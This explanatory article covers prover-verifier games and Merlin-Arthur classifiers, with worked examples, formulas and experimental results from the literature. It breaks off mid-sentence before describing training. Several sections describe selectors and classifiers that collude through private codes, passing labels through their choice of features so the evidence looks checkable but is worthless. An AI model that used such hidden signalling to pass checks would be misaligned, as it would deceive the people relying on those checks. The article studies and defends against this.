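# Prover-verifier games: training classifiers whose decisions can be checked from selected features

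## What is a checkable classifier decision?

A prover-verifier game is a way to train machine-learning models with and against one another. One model, the prover, supplies evidence for an answer, and another, the verifier, evaluates that evidence. In the version with the most developed theory, the verifier is a classifier (a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes), and the evidence is a small part of the input.

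An ordinary image classifier is a neural network that takes in every pixel of an image and outputs a label, perhaps with a confidence score. If it labels a photograph "boat", anyone who doubts the label can check it by looking at the photograph. This shows whether that one label is correct, but not whether the network responded to the hull or to the water around it, so it gives little idea of how the network would label a boat in dry dock.

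If the label instead comes with forty pixels, and the classifier received only those pixels, a checker can ask how often the same pixels appear in photographs of other things. Pixels that show a mast and part of a hull probably don't appear in them often. A patch of sea is not good grounds for the label, because photographs of islands can show sea too. A decision is checkable, in this sense, when it comes with evidence that somebody can test without trusting the model that supplied it.

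The boats and islands come from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which also defines the parts of the scheme exactly. An image with *d* pixels is a list of *d* numbers. A feature is some of those numbers together with their positions, such as a white pixel at one position and a black pixel just below it. A mask is a list of *d* ones and zeros that marks which positions to keep. In the paper's image experiments, at most *k* entries are ones, and every pixel outside the mask takes a baseline or random value. A selector is a function that takes a whole input and returns a feature the input contains, so it can leave things out but cannot add anything. The classifier then maps the feature to the first class, the second class, or "don't know", which is called abstention.

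The blog post *Interactive Classification 2* by Wäldchen defines a feature more abstractly, as the set of all inputs that contain it. A patch of sea is then the set of photographs with that patch in them. The set can also include photographs with shifted or rotated copies of the patch. We can judge how good a feature is by looking at which classes the members of its set belong to.

### Why not highlight the pixels afterwards?

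The more common way to get evidence from an image classifier is to train it on whole images and then compute a saliency map, a heat map meant to show which pixels mattered to the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps, which often look convincing, depend on the classifier at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that explains the network should change a great deal in both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, so the result counts against particular methods, not against saliency maps in general.

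Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, later trained networks to tell cats from dogs on images with a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, which made the watermark a real clue. They trained other networks on images where half of each class had the watermark, making it worthless as a clue, or on images without it. When the watermark no longer went with the class in test images, the score of the networks trained with the clue (the chance of ranking a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat) fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so they had clearly used it. Yet five common explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had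 been a clue or worthless in training explained 2 to 3 percent.

A network may have to process an uninformative watermark to subtract it from the fur underneath, so some importance there need not be a mistake. But that cannot explain why the maps gave the watermark the most importance of all in networks trained without watermarks.

One can test a saliency map by deleting the pixels it highlights and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls, but the deleted pixels have to be replaced with something. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on a classifier of breast MRI scans, scoring each map by how much confidence remained over the course of the deletion (lower is better). When they painted patches black, the best saliency method scored 0.346, barely better than random deletion at 0.355. When they instead removed the patches inside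 the network's computation, the best method scored 0.336 and random deletion 0.512. The result of the test thus depends a good deal on how the pixels are deleted.

If a method selects pixels first and gives the classifier only those, nobody has to estimate afterwards which pixels the classifier used.

### Provers that nobody trusts

The selector may itself be a large and opaque network, so we still need a reason to believe that it picked good evidence. Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, has had a model of this situation since the 1980s, called an interactive proof. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier.

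In a simple example, the prover claims that 8,633 is not prime and sends the factors 89 and 97. The verifier checks the claim by multiplying them. It does not need to be able to find factors itself or know how the prover found them. If the number were prime, no message would pass the check.

Such a procedure is worth having if its verifier is complete and sound, as defined in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021). A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when "yes" is correct, and sound if no prover can convince it of "yes" when the correct answer is "no". Because soundness must hold against every prover, the prover does not need to be trusted.

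Wäldchen and colleagues apply completeness and soundness to classification, using names from a proof system called the Merlin-Arthur protocol. Arthur is the classifier. Merlin is a helpful selector, trained to choose features that lead Arthur to the correct label, and Morgana is an adversarial selector, trained to choose features that lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't indicate which selector chose the features. Completeness is how often Arthur gives the correct label on Merlin's features. Soundness is how often Arthur avoids a wrong label on Morgana's features, either by giving the correct label or by abstaining.

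Here, completeness and soundness are rates measured on a test set, like ordinary accuracy, except that each is taken from the worse of the two classes. Suppose a test set has 1,000 boats and 1,000 islands. When Merlin chooses the features, Arthur classifies 960 boats and 910 islands correctly, so completeness is 91 percent. When Morgana chooses them, Arthur calls 30 of the boats islands and 50 of the islands boats, so soundness is 95 percent. The two rates need to be read together, because a classifier that always abstains has 100 percent soundness but 0 percent completeness.

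Measured soundness is a weaker guarantee than the mathematical definition, which covers every possible prover. A measured soundness of 95 percent describes one Morgana on one sample, and a stronger adversary might fool Arthur more often. The verifier's input differs too. Arthur receives only the feature, whereas the verifier of Anil and colleagues receives the whole input plus a message from the prover.

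Feature selection and adversarial proof began as separate lines of work. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trained one network to pick a few words from a beer review and another to predict the rating from those words alone, an approach now called selective rationalization. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) added adversarial selectors that look for evidence for the wrong class. Anil and colleagues introduced the prover-verifier game in 2021 and made the link to interactive proofs explicit. The Merlin-Arthur classifier, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in 2024, came with guarantees that do not require perfect players. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) had a language model write solutions to school mathematics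 problems for a smaller model to judge, with the aim of improving legibility, meaning how easily a weaker model or a person can check an output. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) returned to selection, hiding parts of a retrieved document and training a language model to answer from what remained or decline.

### How much does a feature reveal?

Whether forty pixels are good evidence for "boat" is a question with a numerical answer. Imagine a dataset with equally many boats and islands, and a feature that occurs in ten of the images, nine boats and one island. The precision of a feature is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the class it was used to support. As evidence for "boat" this one has a precision of 0.9. As evidence for "island" it would have 0.1. (Anil and colleagues use the same word for the share of a verifier's "yes" answers that are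 correct, which is a different quantity.)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Before seeing anything, an observer of this dataset is as unsure of the class as of a fair coin toss, and that is one bit. For a two-way outcome with probability *p* the formula is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and at *p* = 0.9 it gives about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the drop: 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits learned about the class from finding the feature in the image. (The textbook quantity would also average over the images without the feature. Wäldchen and colleagues condition on its presence, since the classifier only ever receives features that are there.)

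| Precision | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The table assumes balanced classes. One exception in ten adds almost half a bit of entropy, which seems a lot. Parcalabescu explains in *Bounding Hallucinations*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Deiseroth and colleagues, that rare errors are the ones nobody can predict, and entropy measures unpredictability.

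A feature can also have high precision without carrying any information. If nine in ten images were boats, a feature with a precision of 0.9 for "boat" would leave the observer exactly as uncertain as before seeing it.

A feature's precision has to be measured on the original inputs, not on the masked images that reach the classifier. Turan shows why in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, using the sea as an example. In the original photographs, sea appears with boats and islands alike, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries zero bits. Suppose a selector sends sea from every boat picture and sky from every island picture. Among the masked images, sea then always indicates a boat and seems to carry a full bit. The classifier is always right, but its evidence is worthless to anybody else because it and the selector are colluding through a private code.

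Precision can seldom be measured by counting matching images, because hardly any two photographs in a large, detailed collection share the same forty pixel values. Estimating the frequencies with a second model requires trusting that model. Completeness and soundness are useful because they are easy to measure and, under assumptions about the dataset and the strength of the adversary, give a lower bound on the average precision of Merlin's features.

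### Informative, used, understood

A person who asks for the evidence behind a label usually wants several things. Precision and mutual information capture only one of these, which is whether the features are informative. This is a fact about the data, so a patch of pixels can be informative even if nobody has trained a classifier.

Whether the classifier used those features, and only those, is a fact about the classifier. Poolpol and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Experiments must establish that a saliency map is faithful. When a classifier receives only the selected features, they are a faithful explanation by construction, since the rest of the image never reaches it. This guarantee does not extend to the selector, which sees the whole image. Wäldchen points out in *Interactive Classification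 2* that the selector in a purely cooperative pair can work out the class from some features and send different ones.

Lei and colleagues assumed that a person can interpret a short selection. This is reasonable for a phrase about a beer's "ruby red-amber color", but much less so for forty scattered pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) has the selector choose among human-interpretable concepts instead of pixels, partly for this reason and partly because the pixel version struggles with large images.

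A decision can meet all of these criteria and still rest on a bad reason. In the example of the watermarked dogs, a selector could send only the watermark as evidence for "dog". If the watermark is on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, its precision is 0.8. The classifier would have used only the watermark, and anyone could see that, but the watermark has nothing to do with dogs. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that features with high mutual information can reflect spurious correlations in the data, and that their guarantee does not separate those from causes. The reader can still see the watermark and object to its use.

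## Why is it not enough to train the selector and the classifier to agree?

The simplest way to train a selector and a classifier is to give them the same goal, which is what Lei and colleagues did with their beer reviews. Their selector assigns every word a probability, and a random draw from these probabilities gives a mask *z* of ones (keep) and zeros (drop). The classifier receives the remaining words and predicts the rating *y*, a number between 0 and 1. Nobody marks the important words in the training data. Both networks learn by minimising one cost:

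$$\text{cost} = \big(f(z \odot x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here *x* is the review, *f* is the classifier and *z* ⊙ *x* is the review after masking. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes every word kept, and the third penalizes every switch between keeping and dropping, so a phrase adds less to the loss than the same number of scattered words. Each word is either kept or dropped, so ordinary gradient descent can't adjust the selector directly. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few masks for each review and make the ones with lower total loss more probable.

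This worked well on their data. When the task was to predict the appearance rating, the selector kept 14 percent of the words, and 96 percent of those were in sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance. The latter figure was 95 percent for smell and 80 percent for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth).

But the loss depends only on whether this particular classifier can predict the rating from these few words, not on whether anyone else would infer the same rating from them.

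### A private code for boats and islands

In the example from Wäldchen and colleagues, the selector shows sea for boats and sky for islands. Under this loss, that code does as well as honest evidence. The table compares the two on equal numbers of boats and islands, where every photograph contains both sea and sky.

| What the selector sends | Classifier's accuracy | Precision of the features | Information about the class |
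|---|---|---|---|
| Hull for boats, palm tree for islands | 100% | 1.0 | 1 bit |
| Sea for boats, sky for islands | 100% | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The first row assumes that no island photograph shows a hull and no boat photograph shows a palm tree. The prediction error is zero in both rows. If a recognisable hull takes more pixels than a patch of sea, the code has a smaller length penalty and therefore a lower total loss.

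This can arise from training alone. Early on, the selector may happen to send sea slightly more often from boats than from islands. The classifier then reduces its error by leaning towards "boat" whenever it receives sea. That lowers the selector's loss for sending sea from boats, so it does so more often.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, point out that cooperative methods estimate a feature's precision in the original data from its precision among the selector's messages. A selector can therefore create a spurious correlation in a dataset that had none.

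Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned the same comparison into a definition. Write *S* for the set of selected positions and *x*<sub>S</sub> for the values there. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it can make,

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S)$$

In words, knowing that the selector chose these features must not change the probability of any label. Feature leakage is defined the same way, with the unselected features in place of the label. They prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values in that set. The sea code fails this test. If we replaced the boat with an island and left the patch of sea unchanged, the selector would send a patch of sky instead.

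### Codes in trained networks

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines L2X, a method that trains a selector and a classifier together. In a test on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the selector could send the classifier only one pixel per image. The classifier was right 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that received all 784 pixels. One pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, but the selector can use the pixel's position to tell the classifier which digit it is, by reserving a position for each digit.

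This is the best solution to the problem the two networks were given. Jethani and colleagues proved that the optimum of such joint training selects at most one feature per input if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and selecting each extra feature increases the penalty. The selected feature doesn't need to be informative.

Detecting a code requires a classifier that has learned what the pixels indicate but not how this selector uses them. A network trained on whole images is unsuitable because masked images are unlike those it was trained on. Retraining a network on the selector's own masked images is worse, since it can learn the code. Jethani and colleagues instead trained a network, EVAL-X, on randomly masked images, with a coin toss deciding whether to hide each pixel. These masks are unrelated to the digit, so the network can learn only from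 the pixel values. They then gave it the features that each trained selector had chosen. On L2X's single pixels, its accuracy was 11.4 percent, about the same as guessing. For INVASE, another joint method, accuracy fell from 93.1 percent with its own classifier to 50.3 percent with EVAL-X.

That last figure calls for caution, because EVAL-X wasn't trained on very small selections either. Coin tosses keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 300. This hardly matters for single pixels, which couldn't identify a digit anyway. For INVASE, it is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from a code and how much from unfamiliar input.

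The researchers repeated the test on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Given the same selections, L2X's own classifier was right 75.0 percent of the time and EVAL-X only 54.0 percent.

A code can also hide a feature that matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, could determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the more useful evidence. The selector can use the blood test to choose the more useful image and pass on only that image, because the classifier can infer the test result from which image arrives. The reader then never learns that the blood test played a part. In artificial data with a similar deciding feature, L2X and INVASE selected that feature for only 24 to 62 percent of inputs, although it mattered for all of them.

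*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) called this problem degeneration in text classification. In its toy example, the selector sends the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. The researchers also looked for degeneration in the method of Lei and colleagues, using beer reviews cut down to the sentences on appearance and limiting the selector to about a fifth of the words. The selector mostly kept colours. From a review praising a dark beer with "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it kept only the colour of the beer. Accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for a classifier that read everything. The researchers suspect that the selector had divided the colour words into one group for good reviews and another for bad ones. But colour is part of how a beer looks, so this evidence is only suggestive.

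In another, more convincing experiment, they gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. The pair then reached an accuracy of 87.0 percent, almost the same as the 87.1 percent for full reviews. The researchers also trained a new classifier on the words that the selector had left out, and it reached 85.8 percent. When they removed words at random instead, a classifier trained on the remaining words reached 83.1 percent. This suggests that the selector had passed on the label while nearly all the evidence for it remained in the words it left out.

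Larger networks don't solve this. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared a small recurrent network with BERT, a much larger network pretrained on a great deal of text. They scored the overlap between the selected words and the words people had marked as relevant to a beer's aroma, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. With the basic cooperative method, the small network scored 41.8 and BERT 32.0. In 48 percent of the test reviews, the BERT classifier gave the right label even though the selection covered at most a fifth of the marked words and at least 30 percent of it was punctuation, articles, prepositions and the like. The researchers attribute this to the way BERT mixes information between words, which by the last layers makes the internal representations of different words so alike that the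 selector has trouble telling a relevant word from a comma.

Liu and colleagues removed the selector's accuracy goal. Only the penalties for length and continuity remained, so the selector kept an arbitrary 10 percent of each review. A classifier trained on these fragments was still right on about 95 percent of the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews was right on only about 58 percent of the same fragments, so the fragments probably contained little about the aroma.

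They take this as evidence that selection creates correlations even in clean data. I​t is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier did much worse on new reviews, and a network can simply memorise fragments of its training set. The experiment does show that high training accuracy is no sign of a good selection. (Their remedy involves an attacker, a selector trained to make the classifier answer wrongly.)

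### Stuck on the wrong sentence

A pair of networks can also settle on poor features without any code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this interlocking. In their example a text has two sentences, the selector may send one of them, and sentence 1 is the more informative. The numbers are losses, which the two networks share:

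| | Classifier has learned sentence 1 | Classifier has learned sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector sends sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector sends sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1. Suppose, however, that the selector starts out sending sentence 2 and the classifier learns to read it, giving a loss of 2. If only the selector switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10, because the classifier has not been trained on that sentence. If only the classifier switches, the loss rises to 20. Neither can lower the loss by switching alone, so both stay with sentence 2.

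Training can get stuck with the selector always sending sentence 1 or always sending sentence 2 because of the shape of the loss. For any fixed classifier, the average loss is a straight line when plotted against how often the selector sends sentence 1. Training also picks the best classifier for each selector, so the resulting loss follows the lowest line at every point. This makes a concave curve, an arch with its low points at the ends, where the selector always sends the same sentence.

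To test how hard it is for cooperative training to recover from a bad start, the researchers first trained a classifier on only the first sentence of each beer review. That sentence is usually about appearance, while the task was to predict the rating for palate. Only 0.2 percent of the test reviews had their marked palate words there. When this first stage lasted ten passes through the data, the selector trained afterward chose the first sentence in 64 percent of the test reviews. When it lasted twenty passes, the selector chose the first sentence in all of them, and accuracy was still 75.6 percent, since reviewers who like a beer's looks tend to like the rest of it too. The accuracy alone would not have shown that the selector was almost always choosing the wrong sentence.

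The researchers caused this failure deliberately, but they also saw milder signs of it in ordinary training. Their fix, A2R, adds a second classifier that reads the whole text, with each part weighted by the selector's probabilities. The selector learns from this second classifier, which trains to some extent on every sentence, and a penalty keeps the two classifiers' predictions close. On ordinary palate reviews, A2R raised the overlap between selected and human-marked words from 51.0 to 58.0. But after twenty passes of the misleading pre-training, A2R still chose the first sentence 97 percent of the time.

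A2R helps training escape a poor solution when a better one exists. But in the boat example, no other solution is better than the code.

### Training the classifier on random subsets

If a code requires the classifier to learn the selector's habits, one way to prevent a code is to keep the classifier from learning them. REAL-X, also by Jethani and colleagues, trains its classifier on random subsets of the features, as they do for EVAL-X. The selector then learns to choose a small number of features that lead this classifier to the right label. In the boat example, the classifier would see random parts of photographs and learn that sea appears with both boats and islands, so the selector would gain nothing by sending it sea.

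On the digits, REAL-X's own classifier reached 93.8 percent and EVAL-X reached 86.7 percent on the same selections, a much smaller gap than for the other methods. This comparison somewhat favors REAL-X, because the researchers trained its classifier and EVAL-X in the same way. For a more independent check, two radiologists looked at 50 of the chest X-rays and ranked four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57. BASE-X is a joint method that the researchers built to resemble REAL-X in everything except how the classifier is trained. The study was small, but the radiologists ranked REAL-X first almost every time.

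The selector still sees the whole input, however, and can convey information through its choice of features. Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset in which each input is two independent coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and the task is to predict their sum. A method that conveys nothing through the choice itself can't always be right unless it shows the classifier both tosses.

Now suppose a classifier is trained on random subsets of the coins, so that it learns the average sum given the coins it receives. When it receives none, it answers 1. A selector that has access to both coins can send neither when the sum is 1, and both when the sum is 0 or 2. The classifier is then always right, although it receives only one coin per input on average. It does this without having learned a code, because the selector sends nothing only when the classifier's default answer is correct.

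Oosterhuis and colleagues tested for leaks on a larger puzzle with ten binary features. They calculated the lowest error that any leak-free method could reach for a given number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had errors below this limit, so all four leak.

How much the selector can leak the label depends on the features. If every photograph containing a certain hull shows a boat, sending the hull can't leak the label, because the hull already settles it. When the features are weaker evidence, a selector that knows the photograph shows a boat can look for whichever patch happens to favour "boat". The patch is really in the photograph, but the classifier will be right more often than the patch alone would justify, because the selector used the label to choose it.

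The classifier also may not have learned what every subset indicates. An image with 784 pixels has 2<sup>784</sup> subsets, and training covers almost none of them. REAL-X requires us to trust a model of the data instead of the selector.

To stop all leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues designed sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), in which the selector starts with every feature hidden and uncovers a few at a time. It bases each choice only on what it has already uncovered, and it can't take a choice back. A feature that stays hidden to the end therefore can't have influenced the selection or the classification, and they prove that the method has neither label nor feature leakage. On small pictures of clothing, SUWR did better with six nine-pixel patches than a method that uses the same patches for every picture did with ten.

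But the selector makes its first choice without seeing the input, so that choice has to follow the same rule every time. If the selector may send only one feature, and the features can occur in any combination, then which feature it sends can't depend on the picture. It can't, for example, find the mast in a photograph and send that. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable under their definition, which suggests that the definition may be stricter than a checker needs. Someone who receives a mast can count how many island photographs contain one, however the selector found it.

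### Giving the remainder to a rival

Yu, Chang and colleagues had proposed a different safeguard in 2019, called complement control. If the selector sends a code, the real evidence stays behind in the part it didn't send. They therefore train a second classifier, the rival, to predict the label from the remainder, and penalise the selector when the rival does well. Write *L*<sub>sel</sub> for the classifier's loss on the selection and *L*<sub>rest</sub> for the rival's loss on the remainder. The selector minimises

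$$L_{\text{sel}} + \lambda \max\big(L_{\text{sel}} - L_{\text{rest}} + h,\ 0\big)$$

plus the usual penalties for length and continuity. The middle term vanishes once the rival's loss exceeds the classifier's by the margin *h*.

This discourages the sea code. When the selector sends a patch of sea from a boat photograph, the hull remains, and the rival can easily recognise a boat. The selector can reduce the penalty only by sending the hull.

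In the experiment where the selector knew the predicted label, adding the rival lowered accuracy on the leftover words from 85.8 to 73.6 percent, while the main classifier's accuracy fell by less than two points. In the experiment with the colour words, the new selector chose "huge tan" and "thick lacing", and accuracy rose from 76.4 to 80.4 percent.

Yu, Chang and colleagues also blanked out the selected words in reviews and asked two people to guess the sentiment and say whether the remaining text was enough to judge it. The readers said it wasn't for 54.0 percent of reviews when the new method selected the words, compared with 43.5 percent for the method of Lei and colleagues. The other reviews still contained enough evidence, partly because a review often makes its point more than once and the selector may send only a few words.

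Later comparisons were less favourable to complement control. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* includes it as a baseline. On movie reviews, the method raised the overlap with human-marked words from 24.1 to 28.0. On beer reviews, it made little difference for aroma and palate, and it lowered the overlap for appearance from 72.8 to 68.2.

There is a deeper problem. Wäldchen and colleagues argue by counterexample that complement control can't support guarantees as general as theirs without further assumptions. Four reviews are enough to show why:

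| Review | Label | Selector sends | Rival receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beer was very good | positive | good | The beer was very |
| The beer was not good | negative | The … good | beer was not |
| The beer was very bad | negative | bad | The beer was very |
| The beer was not bad | positive | The … bad | beer was not |

The selector sends "The" in place of "not", and the classifier learns that "The" reverses the meaning of the other word. With this code, the classifier gets all four reviews right. The rival receives "The beer was very" from one positive review and one negative review, and likewise "beer was not", so it can only guess.

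This result is perfect by the standard of complement control, but the features are worthless. The word "good" occurs in one positive and one negative review, and so does the combination of "The" and "good". The same is true of "bad". Every feature therefore has a precision of 0.5 and provides zero bits of information about whether a review is positive or negative.

An honest selector would send the last two words of each review. All four pairs are different, so each has a precision of 1, and the rival always gets only "The beer was". If the penalties allow two words in two separate pieces, the honest selector and the code both reach the lowest possible loss, so better optimisation would not help. (In their own beer experiments, Yu, Chang and colleagues allowed about eight words in four pieces.)

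The sea code fails against a rival because the hull, which the selector leaves behind, is good evidence on its own. In the four reviews, "very" and "not" are useless without the word that follows them, so once the selector has taken "good" or "bad", the rival has nothing usable left, whether or not the selector conveys the rest of the meaning honestly.

The four reviews are artificial, and it is unknown how often trained networks find codes of this kind. But this code is easy to break, because the word "good" also appears in the second review, which is negative, and the classifier would answer "positive" if it received only that word. The helpful selector never sends "good" alone from that review, and complement control has no other selector that would.

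## How does an adversarial selector change the training?

Training rewards the adversarial selector, Morgana, for making the classifier, Arthur, name the wrong class. If a negative review contains a word that makes Arthur answer "positive", Morgana should therefore send that word.

The same attack works on the sea-and-sky code. Arthur has learned to answer "boat" when shown sea and "island" when shown sky. Every photograph contains both sea and sky, so Morgana sends the sky from each boat photograph and the sea from each island photograph, and Arthur gets all of them wrong.

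Arthur can't trust only Merlin, the helpful selector, because the input doesn't identify who sent a feature. Arthur must therefore give the same answer to a patch of sea whether it comes from Merlin or Morgana, and the only answer Morgana can't exploit is "don't know". If each message named its sender, Arthur could keep using the code with Merlin and answer "don't know" to everything from Morgana. Completeness and soundness would then both be perfect, but the features would still be worthless.

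Merlin's code then stops working, because Arthur also abstains when Merlin sends sea. Merlin does better by sending something that Arthur can safely call a boat, such as a hull. Morgana can't send a hull from an island photograph, because a selector can only send what the photograph contains.

Wäldchen argues in *Interactive Classification 2* that an adversary can exploit any code of this kind. If Arthur accepts a feature unrelated to the class as evidence for "boat", that feature must also occur in photographs of islands, and Morgana can send it from one of those. The argument assumes that Morgana finds the feature, which a real algorithm may fail to do.

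### Why Arthur may abstain

Suppose Arthur had to answer either "boat" or "island" when shown a patch of sea. Morgana could then send patches of sea from photographs in the class Arthur did not name. If every photograph contains sea, Arthur would be wrong about that entire class. Soundness is measured on the worse class, so it would be zero however Arthur was trained.

Wäldchen and colleagues compare soundness with adversarial robustness, the ability of a classifier to keep its answer when someone changes the input imperceptibly. Morgana hides pixels instead of changing them. Covering part of a dog should not make the classifier label it a cat, and covering all of it should at most make the classifier's output uncertain. On this view, we should expect soundness from any classifier that can recognize partly hidden objects.

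### Three players for each class

Chang and colleagues built a version of this game for text, with three players for each class. During training for the class "positive", a factual selector picks words from positive reviews and a counterfactual selector picks words from negative reviews. A discriminator receives one of these selections and estimates the probability that the factual selector made it. Both selectors learn to raise that estimate. Because each selector works on reviews with only one label, identifying the selector also identifies the review's label.

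The class "negative" has its own three players, so every review yields one selection for each label. The researchers call these selections factual and counterfactual rationales. One beer review praised the drink's appearance but complained about its taste and thin body. Its factual rationale included "two inches of frothy light brown head", and its counterfactual rationale was "really light body like water".

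Their theory explains why a code should fail here. It treats a review as a bag of words and gives the best strategy for the counterfactual selector, which is to imitate the factual one as far as the available words allow. For each word,

$$q_{\text{counterfactual}} = \min\big(q_{\text{factual}},\ p_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where the two *q*'s are the shares of reviews from which each selector sends the word, and *p*<sub>other</sub> is the share of reviews in the other class that contain it. Suppose commas occur in 90 percent of reviews of either kind, while "delicious" occurs in 30 percent of positive reviews and 5 percent of negative ones. If the factual selector sends commas, the counterfactual selector can match it exactly, and the discriminator learns nothing from a comma. If the factual selector sends "delicious" whenever it occurs, the counterfactual selector can match only 5 of the 30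 percentage points. With equally many reviews of each kind, a discriminator that receives "delicious" can be 30/35, or about 86 percent, sure that the review is positive. The factual selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class.

The proof assumes that words occur independently within each class and that the selectors choose each word independently. Under that assumption, "good" would be equally strong evidence with or without "not" in front of it. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that real features depend on one another, and that if they didn't, one could model the data directly. The theorem also requires optimal opponents and doesn't establish how informative the words are when the players aren't optimal. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues let the selectors read each word in context, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the networks they trained.

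The experiments used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, beer reviews rated for appearance, aroma and palate, and hotel reviews rated for location, service and cleanliness. They compared the adversarial game with the cooperative method of Lei and colleagues and with a method that first trains a classifier on whole reviews, then trains selectors to find words that sway it. On the Amazon reviews, the game's factual selections scored 43.6 for books and 46.4 for electronics on overlap with the reviewers' own lists of pros and cons, where 100 is perfect agreement. The cooperative method scored 29.5 and 31.3, and the selectors for a fixed classifier scored 39.8 and 38.8.

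For a human comparison, people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read reviews with all unselected words blocked out. For beer reviews, they had to guess both the aspect discussed and whether its rating was positive or negative, so random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time.

| Beer reviews | Cooperative method | Selectors for a fixed classifier | Adversarial game |
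|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance: overlap with annotators | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Appearance: readers right on both | 54% | 46% | 59% |
| Aroma: overlap with annotators | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Aroma: readers right on both | 57% | 44% | 42% |
| Palate: overlap with annotators | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |
| Palate: readers right on both | 50% | 35% | 68% |

The game did best on appearance and palate but clearly lost on aroma. For aroma, readers guessed the rating correctly more often than with the cooperative method (81 against 72 percent) but recognised the aspect less often (48 against 70 percent). The selector found words that conveyed a rating, but many of them were apparently not about smell. The researchers suggest two reasons. Annotated passages about aroma often mix praise and criticism, and each selector looks for only one of these. A selector also sometimes adds irrelevant words with the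 right sentiment to reach the required length.

The counterfactual selections misled readers fairly often. They named the opposite of the true rating for 68 percent of the selections on appearance and 69 percent on palate, compared with 50 percent by chance. They could not abstain and were instructed to guess at random if necessary.

All of the overlap scores are probably a little too high. The researchers tried several settings for each method and chose the best using the same annotated reviews they reported scores on, because there were too few to set some aside. Agreement with annotators is also only indirect evidence that the networks weren't using a code.

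### The Merlin-Arthur losses

Wäldchen and colleagues reduced the cast to one Arthur, one Merlin and one Morgana for all classes together. Arthur is a neural network that receives a masked image and gives a probability to each class and to "don't know". Merlin and Morgana each choose a mask that keeps at most *k* pixels. With *A* for Arthur's probabilities, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{Merlin}} = -\log A(\text{correct})$$

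$$L_{\text{Morgana}} = -\log\big(A(\text{correct}) + A(\text{don't know})\big)$$

Merlin chooses the mask that minimises the first loss, and Morgana chooses the mask that maximises the second. Arthur's probabilities add up to 1, so the sum inside Morgana's logarithm is 1 minus the total probability he gives to wrong labels. Morgana is therefore maximising that total.

Arthur minimises a weighted average of the two,

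$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{Merlin}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{Morgana}}$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. "Don't know" counts as fully acceptable in Morgana's term and earns nothing in Merlin's. Arthur therefore gains from abstaining on features that Morgana can use and loses by abstaining on features that only Merlin sends.

The training runs as follows:

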